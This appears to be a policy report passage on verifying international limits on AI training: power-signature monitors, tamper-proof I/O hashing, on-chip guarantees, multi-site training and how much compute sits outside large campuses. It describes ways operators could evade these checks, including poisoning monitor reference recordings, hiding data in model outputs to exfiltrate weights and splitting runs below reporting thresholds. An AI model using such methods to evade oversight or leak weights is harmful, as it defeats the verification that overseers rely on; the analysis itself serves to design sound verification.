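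The monitor depends on a reference recording that covers all permitted activity and contains no training. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the monitor raised an almost constant alarm whenever the chip idled, so inspectors would have noticed the mistake. Including training in the reference was more dangerous because the monitor then missed training without any sign that something was wrong. Adding 18 five-second samples of training, 90 seconds in total, to 340 samples of permitted work completely hid one kind of disguised training. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely to prevent an operator from slipping training into it.

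The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. At that rate, probes on all 400,000 chips at Abilene would raise about 45,000 an hour. Inspectors could instead probe a random sample, as in a chip count. Probes on 299 chips would probably catch a forbidden run that used 1% of the campus's chips, with about 34 false alarms an hour. But the operator could steer the run away from any chip with a visible probe, so inspectors would have to put dummy probes on many of the others.

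A campus with uniform hardware makes this kind of check easier, because a signature recorded on one rack is more likely to fit the rest. A cloud region with several generations of chips might need a separate recording for each combination of chip and workload. Kimpson's experiment used only one chip, so it doesn't show how well signatures carry over, even between identical chips.

The developer's own research makes workloads harder to classify because experiments change constantly. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a workload classifier would likely need an update, with access to the developer's code, whenever a new type of workload appeared. Many of OpenAI's experiments would probably be variations on familiar types, but the frontier developers with the most to hide are also the most likely to invent new ones.

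Checking for training in a building that should have none is also much easier than telling a permitted training run from a forbidden one. Chip activity probably looks almost the same whatever the data is about. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out, a model answering questions about sports should look very much like the same model answering questions about cybersecurity. A developer could make inspection easier by reserving some buildings for inference, though it would lose some flexibility. This would be harder for the provider of a shared region, because customers change what they run from hour to hour.

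### Recording everything that enters and leaves

Even if inspectors missed a secret training run, the developer would have to get the resulting model or its answers out of the data center to use them elsewhere. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, proposes a device that would keep a tamper-proof record of all data entering and leaving a data center.

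The device would calculate a hash of each piece of data, which is a short code that changes if the data changes and doesn't reveal the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes and their times, and the developer would keep the data. Inspectors could later choose some hashes at random and require the developer to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would rerun the declared work and check that it produced the recorded output, without showing them the data. As in a chip count, about 3,200 random checks would probably be enough to find a false record if 0.1% were false, however much traffic there was.

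Neither side would have to trust the other's processors, because optical splitters would give each side a copy of the light passing through the fiber. The developer could confirm that only hashes went to the inspectors, and the inspectors could confirm that the developer hadn't tampered with the hashes. Because headers and message timing can also carry hidden signals, the device would overwrite spare header fields with random numbers that the two sides generated together, and would release messages on a fixed schedule.

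This design covers only what crosses the boundary, so secret work could continue inside as long as its results didn't leave. A developer could also hide information in a model's answers. Small rounding differences make it hard to rerun inference exactly, and a check that tolerates them would let a developer hide about 0.1 bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 chips answering at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

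Exactly repeatable inference would close most of this gap, and Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software for it. Using separate buildings for training and for serving customers would also help. When both happen behind the same network device, a terabyte of other data can be hidden in the constant stream of answers to customers. A building used only for training has no reason to send out such a stream, so the terabyte would be harder to disguise.

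A dedicated campus helps mainly because one developer holds all the data and can answer every challenge. It also has a single perimeter where inspectors can look for unlisted cables, which matters because the design fails if data can leave another way, such as by radio or over the power lines. A campus may still need many devices, since Cankaya and colleagues expect that traffic at this scale would have to pass through many processors instead of one gateway.

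A cloud region has more traffic between buildings than a single-developer campus, and each link that leaves a building is another route by which data could get out. Much of the traffic also belongs to customers, some of whom may encrypt it with keys that the provider doesn't have. The provider then couldn't answer a challenge without their help. Even with the keys, it would have to send hundreds of companies' secrets to a facility that a foreign government had helped design.

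Nobody has built the device yet. A simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled 39 megabits a second, while a typical data center link carries 100 gigabits a second. They argue, however, that existing network hardware can work at full speed, and they estimate that a demonstration would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

### Verification hardware and a neutral data center

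The facility that reruns the work is as important as the device that records it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a system with both. Simple, narrow-purpose hardware in each data center would commit the operator to a record of its computations. The parties would jointly build and guard a neutral data center to check samples of the underlying data, and only the result of each check would leave that facility.

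The parties would have to trust the neutral data center, but they could inspect and watch it together. They would also have to be sure that the developer's site was using no other network equipment. The verification hardware is easier to trust than an advanced AI chip, because manufacturers can make it with older technology and rival states could test it or produce it together.

As an alternative to new network hardware, Harack and colleagues suggest confidential computing, a feature of some current AI chips that lets two parties run a computation on private data and see only the result. This could be quicker to introduce at a campus with suitable chips, but it requires each state to trust chips whose complete structure it can't check without destroying them. It would be hard to ask this of Chinese inspectors at a campus full of Nvidia chips.

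Harack and colleagues conclude that rules on data center computing are not verifiable today but would be after about five years of serious effort. They think hardware outside the chips could be ready after as little as several months of focused work, but leave open how difficult and expensive it would be to install everywhere. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

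Concentrating compute would make the installation easier, but Harack and colleagues don't rely on it. They deliberately assume developers could train large models across many small data centers with little loss, so their system has to work at those sites too. They also advise states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive equipment such as advanced military hardware. This advice is easier to follow at a campus built for a commercial developer than at a facility that also hosts government computing.

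Interviews and whistleblower programs could start much sooner because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues are unsure how well these would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A campus probably helps little here, because while thousands of people may know that the site exists, the few who know what a particular run is for mostly work in the developer's offices.

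### Guarantees built into the chips

A more ambitious idea is to build the checks into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses pairing each AI chip with a "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor would produce verifiable statements about what the chip had done and could block work that broke agreed rules.

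Rival states would worry about secret weaknesses in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the states could develop it together and justify every choice, or use two guarantee processors, one from each side, and shut the chip down if their outputs disagreed. They think the second processor might raise the overhead from 5% to 10% of a chip's cost. Inspectors would also monitor the factories and test a random sample of the finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised device in a batch that contained 1,000 of them.

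This is the least mature of the proposals. Harack and colleagues expect that chips with new mechanisms would take several years to reach production and become a meaningful share of the total. The chips already at Abilene and Colossus 2 would have to be monitored another way or replaced.

On-chip reporting is also the proposal that would most reduce the campus's advantage. If every chip reliably reported its own work, inspectors would learn as much from a chip in a shared cloud building as from one at Abilene. Concentrating chips on one campus would be more useful during the transition, when inspectors would still have to monitor many older chips.

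### When a campus takes tenants

Many of these advantages come from having a single user, so a campus loses them once it rents to others. At Colossus 2, inspectors would have to negotiate with SpaceX and each of its tenants. A meter shared by several tenants would record overlapping jobs, and signatures would have to cover software from competing developers. Inspectors challenging a hash of Anthropic's traffic would probably have to go to Anthropic instead of SpaceX.

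According to Forlini, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that cloud suppliers that compete with it may learn about its business and computing needs. Inspectors would therefore have to withhold their records of each tenant's workloads from the campus owner.

When a developer rents compute, inspectors can use the provider's records as a second source. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the data cloud providers already collect cover the main indicators needed for monitoring, and that software can use such data to recognize AI training when customers cooperate. The software recognizes training less well when a developer splits it among several providers. In April 2026 the paper found no systematic tests against customers who disguised their work, and Kimpson's experiments have only begun to provide them.

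Inspectors could treat the site as several smaller dedicated campuses if each tenant had its own building, electricity meter and network connection. A site where tenants shared halls and the owner moved capacity among them would be almost as hard to check as a cloud region.

Some developers may go back to having their own sites. Forlini reports that Anthropic has begun a program called Anthropic Direct, under which partners will provide and manage data centers for the company, with $125.2 billion in rent over five-year leases. Inspectors would then deal with only one developer at each site, unless Anthropic later rented out spare capacity.

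## Training one model across several sites

Inspectors can learn about a training run by inspecting a campus only if the run takes place there. Developers have mostly kept large runs on one site because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and fast connections are much cheaper over a few hundred meters than over a few hundred kilometers. But several developers have trained models in more than one data center at once, and volunteers who joined and left during the run trained a fairly large model over the internet.

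### How much data the chips exchange

Developers usually split the training text among groups of chips, each of which holds a complete copy of the model. At every step, each group calculates slightly different changes to the model's internal numbers, or parameters. The groups average these changes and all apply the result, which keeps the copies identical. No group can start the next step until this exchange is finished, so one slow group or connection delays all the others.

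Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and the groups send two bytes for each. An update is then two terabytes, or 16 terabits, and sending it takes:

exchange time = 16 terabits ÷ connection speed

The table assumes that each step takes five seconds of calculation and that the chips wait while the update travels.

| Connection | Time per exchange | Time spent waiting, exchange at every step | Time spent waiting, exchange every 100 steps |
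|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Gbit/s | 53 minutes | 99.8% | 86% |
| 400 Gbit/s | 40 seconds | 89% | 7% |
| 100 Tbit/s | 0.16 seconds | 3% | 0.03% |

With a connection between sites of 400 gigabits a second, four times the speed of a typical data center link, the chips would be idle 89% of the time. Exchanging data every hundred steps instead of every step makes the same connection usable, because average traffic falls from 3.2 terabits a second to 32 gigabits.

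The drawback is that the copies drift apart between exchanges, since each learns from different data. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, is the best-known way to bring them back together. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, and the sites then calculate:

Δ = average over all sites of (θ_start − θ_site)

Here θ_start is the model every site started the round with, and θ_site is one site's copy at the end. DiLoCo treats Δ as the result of one large training step and applies it to θ_start with momentum, so changes in the same direction build up from round to round. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) note in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that this produces a much better model than averaging the copies.

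Training across several sites still loses some learning efficiency. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the 2023 experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, but the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the run's computing by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a run at one site.

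Google found almost no loss in newer tests with eight groups of chips. A model with five billion parameters averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks and 58.8% on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1% and 58.7% for conventional training. After further training, it did worse on a knowledge test (18.6% against 21.4%) and much better on a math test (35.4% against 23.8%), so individual scores are probably noisy. The largest model in these comparisons had nine billion parameters, while Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth had two trillion, so it isn't clear that either the 1.5-fold penalty or the near-zero one would hold at that size.

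### Large campuses joined by dedicated fiber

"Decentralized training" can mean training one model across a few enormous campuses linked by private cables, or across many small clusters on ordinary internet connections.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical ten-gigawatt training run across 23 data centers in the eastern United States, each beside a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. A 4,800 km fiber network would connect the sites. Together they could finish a run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations in about 100 days.

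The sites in this design exchange updates at every step, so there is no loss of learning efficiency. It relies on very fast connections instead. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, which at two bytes each makes an update of about 1.15 petabits. At 6 petabits a second, the exchange takes:

1.15 ÷ 6 + 0.024 ≈ 0.22 seconds

Light takes 0.024 seconds to travel through 4,800 km of glass fiber. Each training step takes about 4.8 seconds to calculate, so the exchanges between sites would add less than 5% to the training time, or at most five days over the whole run.

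Six petabits a second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. But Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost about $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the data centers and another $150 billion for their servers. Permits for a cable through many states could be a bigger obstacle than its price. The links would also add points of failure.

Developers have already done this on a smaller scale. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several neighboring buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) also lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as trained in more than one data center, though neither company has published the distances.

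Microsoft has a more ambitious plan for a network of large AI data centers that can train models together "across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions" (Azure is its cloud service). Its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin is meant to reach several gigawatts. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* quotes SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel as saying Microsoft had signed fiber contracts worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers. That is more than 20 times the cost of Epoch's hypothetical network, so the contracts presumably cover much more than training.

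### The trouble at Colossus 1

SpaceX's failed attempt to join Colossus 1 to two campuses more than 10 miles away suggests that linking campuses is harder than Epoch's arithmetic implies. According to 卜's *SpaceX“出租算力之谜”有了解释*, a longer account in Chinese of the Bloomberg report that Constantin relayed, SpaceX had wanted to train its most advanced models on all three campuses as one cluster. The other two campuses used mostly Blackwell chips, which would have had to wait for the older chips at Colossus 1.

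Distance alone probably doesn't explain the signal delays SpaceX had. Light travels through 10 miles of fiber in about 80 microseconds, a tiny fraction of a training step that lasts several seconds. The distance could matter if SpaceX was splitting individual calculations between campuses, because the chips would have to communicate many times within each step. Otherwise, Colossus 1's aging network equipment is the more likely cause.

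One training run can also use different generations of chips. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a small model on eight groups of Google's TPUs from two generations, in which the slowest group ran 18% behind the fastest. They added another 10% of variation to make the test harder. When every group had to wait for all the others, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When the groups kept going and a coordinating program merged whatever results had arrived, that figure rose to 100%, but the model's scores fell from 54.4% to 51.4% on text and from 37.6% to 25.7% on images. Having the program wait briefly for late results restored the scores to about their original levels without reducing the time spent on useful work.

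SpaceX's failure is good evidence that a developer can't simply run a cable between two existing campuses and use them as one. It is weaker evidence about campuses designed to work together from the start, or about a company with Google's software.

### Small clusters on ordinary connections

Typical home internet connections upload about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI calculated that conventional training of a 671-billion-parameter model like DeepSeek-V3 over such connections would take 5,000 years. Researchers have since found several ways to reduce the network traffic, and the reductions multiply when combined.

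One way is to send the model in pieces. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo divides the parameters into 24 fragments and exchanges one at each step, so each fragment is exchanged every 24 steps. The chips continue calculating while the fragment travels. For the trillion-parameter model, a fragment would be about 0.67 terabits and take 1.7 seconds to send at 400 gigabits a second. Google's system allows two steps for each exchange, or ten seconds in the example, so the chips would hardly have to wait.

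Google DeepMind reported in April 2026 that it had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions with only 2 to 5 gigabits a second between them (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). Training ran more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have allowed. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second where conventional training needed 198. The test shows that a large company can train across regions without building special cables, though it used Google's own data centers, not a network of small clusters. If traffic grew in proportion to model size, a trillion-parameter model would need about 170 to 420 gigabits a second, or a handful of typical data center links.

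The largest training run by separate participants over the internet produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join or leave at any time. At most 20 participants contributed at a time, with an average of 16.9, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. A validator program tested whether each contribution improved the model, ranked the participants and chose which updates to use.

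Each participant trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, before exchanging an update. It sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, using two bits for the value and 12 for its position instead of the usual 32 bits. The saving was:

(4,096 ÷ 64) × (32 ÷ 14) ≈ 146

Together with the 30-step interval, this cut average traffic by a factor of about 4,400. The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were training about 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1, an earlier training run over the internet, reached about 82% with a model one-seventh the size.

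Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in ordinary data centers on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6% but did better on most of the common-sense tests. These are respectable results for Covenant-72B, although LLaMA-2 dates from 2023.

### How far behind the frontier

The usual estimate of the computing in a training run is six operations per parameter for every token. Covenant-72B trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens:

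6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

The Abilene campus could perform that many operations in 16 minutes at a quarter of its peak speed. Covenant's participants would have needed about 80 days at the reported batch sizes.

Grok 4's training run, the largest with a public estimate, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI, or roughly 1,000 times as many. Grok 3 was the first known model above 10²⁶, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027. The computing used in frontier runs has been growing about fivefold a year, so the biggest runs of 2026 are probably several times larger than Grok 4's, which would make the gap wider than 1,000-fold.

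Training over the internet has grown faster than frontier training, at about 20-fold a year since 2020. In December 2025, Epoch AI calculated that it would catch up in five and a half years if both rates held, but doubted that developers of internet training could find enough chips this decade. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, was the largest of its kind. At its peak speed, it could have completed a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, which is one twenty-fifth the size of Grok 4's. A network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's, worth about $30 billion, might reach 3 × 10²⁷ operations, but nobody has assembled anything close to that for AI.

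Memory is another limit for volunteers, because DiLoCo requires every participant to hold the whole model. Pluralis Research, a startup, instead gives each participant only some of the model's layers and compresses the data they exchange by up to a hundredfold. It has used this method to train a model with 7.5 billion parameters on volunteers' machines.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than the initial training on text. The machines that generate rollouts can use a copy of the model that is two to five steps old, so they don't have to wait for the latest update. For INTELLECT-2, the startup Prime Intellect had more than 800 machines generate rollouts, and they used about four times as much computing as the machines that adjusted the model. INTELLECT-2 started from an existing model, which made the job much smaller. But as developers put more of their computing into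 reinforcement learning, a smaller share of a training run needs to be in one place.

### Lawful reasons to spread out

Developers most often train across several sites to get enough electricity, so the practice doesn't necessarily mean they are hiding something. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said that some sites could readily support a gigawatt but that five gigawatts would "take some work". Requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI.

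Much of the existing generating capacity goes unused. The Rock Springs gas plant in Maryland generates only 2% of what it could in a year, because it runs mainly when demand peaks. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the American grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centers if those centers cut their power use for about 22 hours a year. That power is scattered across the country, so the data centers would have to be too. Utilities may also prefer several smaller customers to one very large one, in case the AI developer goes bankrupt.

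Reliability is another reason to use this software. If each chip fails once a year on average, a run on 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. In simulations by Douillard, Rush and colleagues, conventional training did useful work 58% of the time under these conditions, even when it could drop broken machines and continue. Splitting the chips into eight loosely connected groups raised this to 88%. A developer might therefore want the software even if all its chips were on one campus. Inspectors who found it there would learn little about whether the developer planned to use hidden sites.

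Spreading a training run across several sites also protects it from the loss of one to a storm, a power cut or an attack. If a run used four campuses and one went offline for several days, as Abilene reportedly did in its first winter, the other three could keep training.

Most developers still seem to prefer large campuses when they can get the power. The record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In its analysis of the ten-gigawatt run, Epoch expected companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to link several sites for clusters above ten gigawatts. Each of those sites would still draw hundreds of megawatts or more.

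### What linked campuses do to a declaration

Linked campuses are no harder to find than separate ones. The smallest site in Epoch's design uses 300 megawatts, and data centers become hard to recognize in satellite images only below about 10 megawatts. Inspectors could still measure the site's power and count its chips.

When a developer trains one model across several sites, a declaration for one site doesn't describe the whole training run. Suppose an agreement limits runs to 10²⁷ operations, and a developer uses three campuses that each contribute 4 × 10²⁶. Inspectors at any one campus would see work equal to 40% of the limit, although the whole run exceeded it by 20%. If the campuses were in different countries, each government could accurately declare its own site without reporting a violation.

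The remedy is to declare runs as well as sites. Each large run could have its own ID number, and every contributing site would report that number and its share of the computing. Inspectors would then add up the shares. Google's software complicates this because it can add spare chips during a run and release them later. In one set of tests, the number of groups of chips rose from four to as many as 16 for part of the training. The entry for each run would therefore have to record which sites took part and when.

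Some checks would still work at each site. Chips within a site still exchange results at every training step, even if the sites rarely exchange results with each other, so a power meter on the building should still detect the regular rise and fall in power use that training causes. The meter wouldn't show that another building 1,000 km away was working on the same model.

Traffic between the sites could show that. Inspectors have an opportunity here that a single campus doesn't give them, because updates have to travel between campuses. In conventional training, these updates would be easy to detect, since training the trillion-parameter model would generate an average of 3.2 terabits of traffic a second in a regular pattern. With Covenant's compression, an update for the same model would be only about 27 gigabytes, sent once every 30 steps. A busy campus could easily hide that in its ordinary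 traffic. Even the 40-megabit-per-second covert channel that Cankaya and colleagues described could carry it out in about an hour and a half.

The fastest connection in Google's four-region test also reached about a sixtieth of the 300-gigabit threshold in the 2024 US proposal, so the four regions would not have counted as one cluster.

### What small clusters do to a declaration

A more basic problem with small clusters is that inspectors may not know they exist. Eight clusters of 8,000 H100e would provide the 64,000 that a developer needs to reach 10²⁷ operations in a year, and each would be just below the size that outsiders can reliably recognize. With the efficiency loss that Epoch AI estimates for DiLoCo, the developer would need 14 such clusters, or 112,000 H100e.

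Dispersal therefore makes the sites harder to see but requires buying more chips. Even under this pessimistic estimate, a government determined to break an agreement could probably afford 75% more hardware. It would also have to staff and supply 14 secret sites, any one of which could expose the others.

Who controls the clusters matters as much as how they are connected. Kryś and colleagues propose calling training "distributed" if one organization coordinates it across distant sites, and "decentralized" if a community supplies the chips and nobody is in charge. By these definitions, the 14 secret clusters would be distributed, like Microsoft's network. Inspectors who found one cluster could therefore hold a government or company responsible for the rest.

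Decentralized training has no obvious party to submit a declaration, or to order a halt. If a participant leaves, another can take its place, and participants in different countries may never learn each other's names. Kryś and colleagues note that no project had become fully decentralized by 2025. Covenant-72B came closer than earlier projects because it let strangers join, but it still depended on a validator to choose the updates. Participants also exchanged those updates through storage at Cloudflare, an American internet company. A regulator could have asked Cloudflare for records or told it to close the accounts.

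The same methods make it easier for a developer to rent chips from several cloud providers and stay below each one's reporting threshold, which Kryś and colleagues call "compute structuring". Providers could look for it by comparing how much data their customers send and to which addresses, but only if they shared this information. The developer could make the pattern less obvious by exchanging updates between sites less often. INTELLECT-1's participants already trained for 38 minutes between exchanges.

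### Whether governments need to act now

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing, told Transformer that fears about decentralized training were overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data center capacity to train a frontier model, even across many sites, and governments can track their chip purchases. Cloud providers know who rents large amounts of computing from them. Small sites would also need huge fiber connections, and construction of these would be easy to spot.

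The argument about fiber is weaker after Google's 2026 test, which used connections of a kind that data centers often already have. The points about owners and chips still hold because they don't depend on the network. Low-communication training changes where the chips can be, but it doesn't reduce how many a developer needs, and so far it has tended to require more. Kryś and colleagues also expect the largest companies to stay ahead, since they can adopt any method smaller groups invent and use it on far more chips.

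The thousandfold gap gives governments some time to respond to volunteer networks. Kryś and colleagues suggest that if these networks stay well behind the frontier and defenses against misuse improve, governments may not need to intervene. Whether that holds for an international agreement depends on the agreement's compute limit. Training Covenant-72B took about 1/2,000 of the computing allowed by a limit of 10²⁷ operations, but it would exceed a limit of 10²³. The training ran on only about 160 chips at a time, so no system for finding large data centers would have detected it if the developers had kept it secret.

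## How much AI compute lies outside the large campuses, and whether oversight would add to it

A developer needs about 64,000 H100e to finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations within a year. Whether it could find that many chips outside the large campuses depends partly on how many are already outside them. Epoch AI estimates that the nearly 100 data centers in its database held 46% of the world's working AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%.

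### The share on large sites

Epoch gives the share only as a percentage, but the sites' power capacity allows a rough conversion to chips. The 99 sites on Epoch AI's latest list have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. The five largest average about 1,100 H100e per megawatt, and many smaller sites have older or slower chips, so 1,000 is a reasonable guess for the whole list. The listed sites would then hold about 15.7 million H100e, and the world total would be:

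15.7 million ÷ 0.46 ≈ 34 million H100e

That leaves about 18 million H100e elsewhere, with a range of 4 to 37 million across Epoch's interval. The low end is hard to believe because it implies a world total of only 20 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated working capacity at 12 to 16 million H100e at the end of 2025 and projected two- to threefold growth in 2026, which would give 24 to 48 million. If the 18 million estimate is about right, 64,000 H100e would be roughly a third of one percent of the untracked capacity.

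Most of the tracked sites are also far smaller than Abilene, averaging about 160 megawatts. The five largest hold about 4.9 million H100e, or a seventh of the estimated world total. One of them, Colossus 2, accounts for 1.475 million, up from the 1.112 million Epoch listed in late November.

Even developers with a dedicated campus can have most of their compute elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025. Its Abilene campus had 250,000 working the following April, equal to about 15% of that total. If OpenAI's total quadrupled in 2026, as Epoch thought likely, a million H100e at Abilene would still be about 15%. Anthropic had around 500,000 H100e at New Carlisle, out of a total of a million or more. xAI's compute was the most concentrated, with about 550,000 of its 600,000 to 700,000 H100e at the two Colossus sites. The share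 of a developer's compute covered by inspecting its best-known sites could therefore range from a small fraction to most of it.

### Why untracked compute is mostly not hidden

Epoch AI's database leaves out many data centers that nobody is hiding. It mostly excludes sites that opened before 2024, and its researchers generally study the largest sites first. Coverage is also better in the United States than elsewhere. Epoch AI warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. The database had 13 sites when it launched in November 2025 and 86 by September 2026, when Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44%. The growth reflects both new construction and continued research.

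Well-known companies probably own most of the chips outside the sites Epoch AI tracks. According to Epoch, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If their share is still about the same, they would have 25% of the world's compute at untracked sites even if they owned every chip at the tracked ones. That is nearly half of all untracked compute. Their actual share of it must be larger, because SpaceX and others own some of the tracked sites.

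An agreement could require these companies to declare all their chips, including those in cloud regions and mixed-use facilities. Inspectors would then have many buildings to check, but the chips in them would be declared. The harder part is the 29% that belongs to everyone else, some of it at well-known sites such as Colossus and the rest spread among many smaller owners.

Much of this compute is used for work that an agreement on frontier AI would have no reason to restrict. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Epoch AI suggests that some of the rest went to smaller developers and to running models that anyone can download. Other uses include biology, robotics and social media recommendation systems.

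Chips in ordinary use could still be moved to forbidden training. By outside estimates, Meta split its chips about evenly between recommendations and frontier AI in mid-2025, and it then moved to favor frontier AI. A violator that already had a large recommendation business could redirect its chips without building a secret site, so inspectors would have to check workloads at declared sites to detect this.

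The share of compute held outside the leading developers may also shrink. In an illustration from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the world total. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. Overseers would then have fewer users to ask about, though not necessarily fewer sites, since both companies rent from many suppliers.

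### Chinese sites are much smaller

Gigawatt campuses are so far mainly American. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100 equivalents. That was about 7% of Colossus 2 when Epoch compared them in early November, and it is 5.5% of the newer Colossus figure. Epoch's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives 123,000 H100 equivalents for a larger campus in the same region, which ByteDance may be using.

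| Site | AI compute (H100e) | IT power (MW) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 1,184 |
| OpenAI Stargate, Abilene | 1,019,000 | 824 | 1,237 |
| VNET Bayin, Ulanqab | 123,000 | 221 | 557 |
| Huawei Horinger, Hohhot | 81,000 | 170 | 476 |
| Huawei Wuhu | 53,000 | 197 | 269 |
| Envision Galaxy, Ulanqab | 48,000 | 118 | 407 |

The Chinese figures are especially uncertain. On November 6, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e because it had revised its view of which chips were inside, according to its *AI data centers updates*. Its power estimate hardly changed. An error that large would be unlikely at Abilene, where the builder disclosed the number and type of chips.

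Earlier in 2026, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated that China had access to about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About a million of these were in other countries, and Chinese companies used them remotely. The remaining 1.8 million were in China, only about 20% more than Colossus 2 has today. The Chinese total has probably grown since the estimate.

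In China, the equivalent of an American gigawatt campus may be spread across a whole city. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that Ulanqab, 350 km from Beijing, had attracted 84 data center projects by the end of 2025. Data services in the city used 4 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in the first half of 2026, an average of about 920 megawatts. That is comparable to a gigawatt campus, but Alibaba operates nearly half the data centers and other companies operate the rest, and some of the electricity goes to ordinary computing. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 633 data centers across China that were officially classed as large or hyperscale in 2023.

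This may change within a few years. Epoch expects the VNET campus to reach 388,000 H100e and 700 megawatts in the third quarter of 2027. The energy company Envision plans to expand a campus in Ulanqab to two gigawatts, and the first 120 megawatts are already working, according to Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* (2026). The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia* relays a Bloomberg report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek also wants a gigawatt site there, partly open by the end of 2027.

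### What the difference means for a US-China agreement

An agreement that covered only very large sites would apply almost entirely to the United States. A threshold of 500,000 H100e would include at least five American campuses and none of the Chinese sites in the table. A threshold of 100,000 H100e would include the VNET campus but not Horinger. China might find a rule limited to very large sites attractive, but the United States would have little reason to accept it. The threshold would have to be well below the size of a gigawatt campus to give each side a comparable view of the other's compute.

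A power threshold would apply to Chinese sites at lower levels of compute than American sites, because the chips at Chinese sites do less computing for the same electricity. One hundred megawatts of IT power corresponds to about 48,000 H100e at Horinger in China and 118,000 at Colossus 2 in the United States. Chinese negotiators would probably notice this difference.

Concentration also makes inspection easier for China than for the United States. Chinese inspectors could see 1.475 million H100e by visiting a single campus in Memphis, while American inspectors would have to visit 18 sites the size of Horinger to see as much.

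China would still have its own reasons to worry that declarations were incomplete. If 17 million of the 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 were outside Chinese control, 1% of that would be about 170,000 H100e, more than the largest Chinese site in the table has. Chinese inspectors might know exactly what was at Colossus 2 and still be unable to rule out an undeclared cluster of 170,000 H100e in an American cloud region.

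The chips that Chinese companies rent abroad complicate both American and Chinese declarations. ChinaTalk estimates that these total 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e, with the largest projects in Southeast Asia. Neither Washington nor Beijing could open a data center in Malaysia to inspectors on its own. An agreement between the two would have to count these chips through the companies that rent them, or include the host countries.

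### A violator's choice

The displacement argument holds that watching the campuses would push forbidden work into smaller sites. That is plausible, but a violator would have to compare the lower risk of detection with the money and time that dispersal takes. It also has the option of not breaking the agreement at all. Suppose being caught would cost it L, and inspectors would catch it with probability p on a campus and q at dispersed sites. Dispersal is the better way to cheat only if:

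extra cost of dispersal < (p − q) × L

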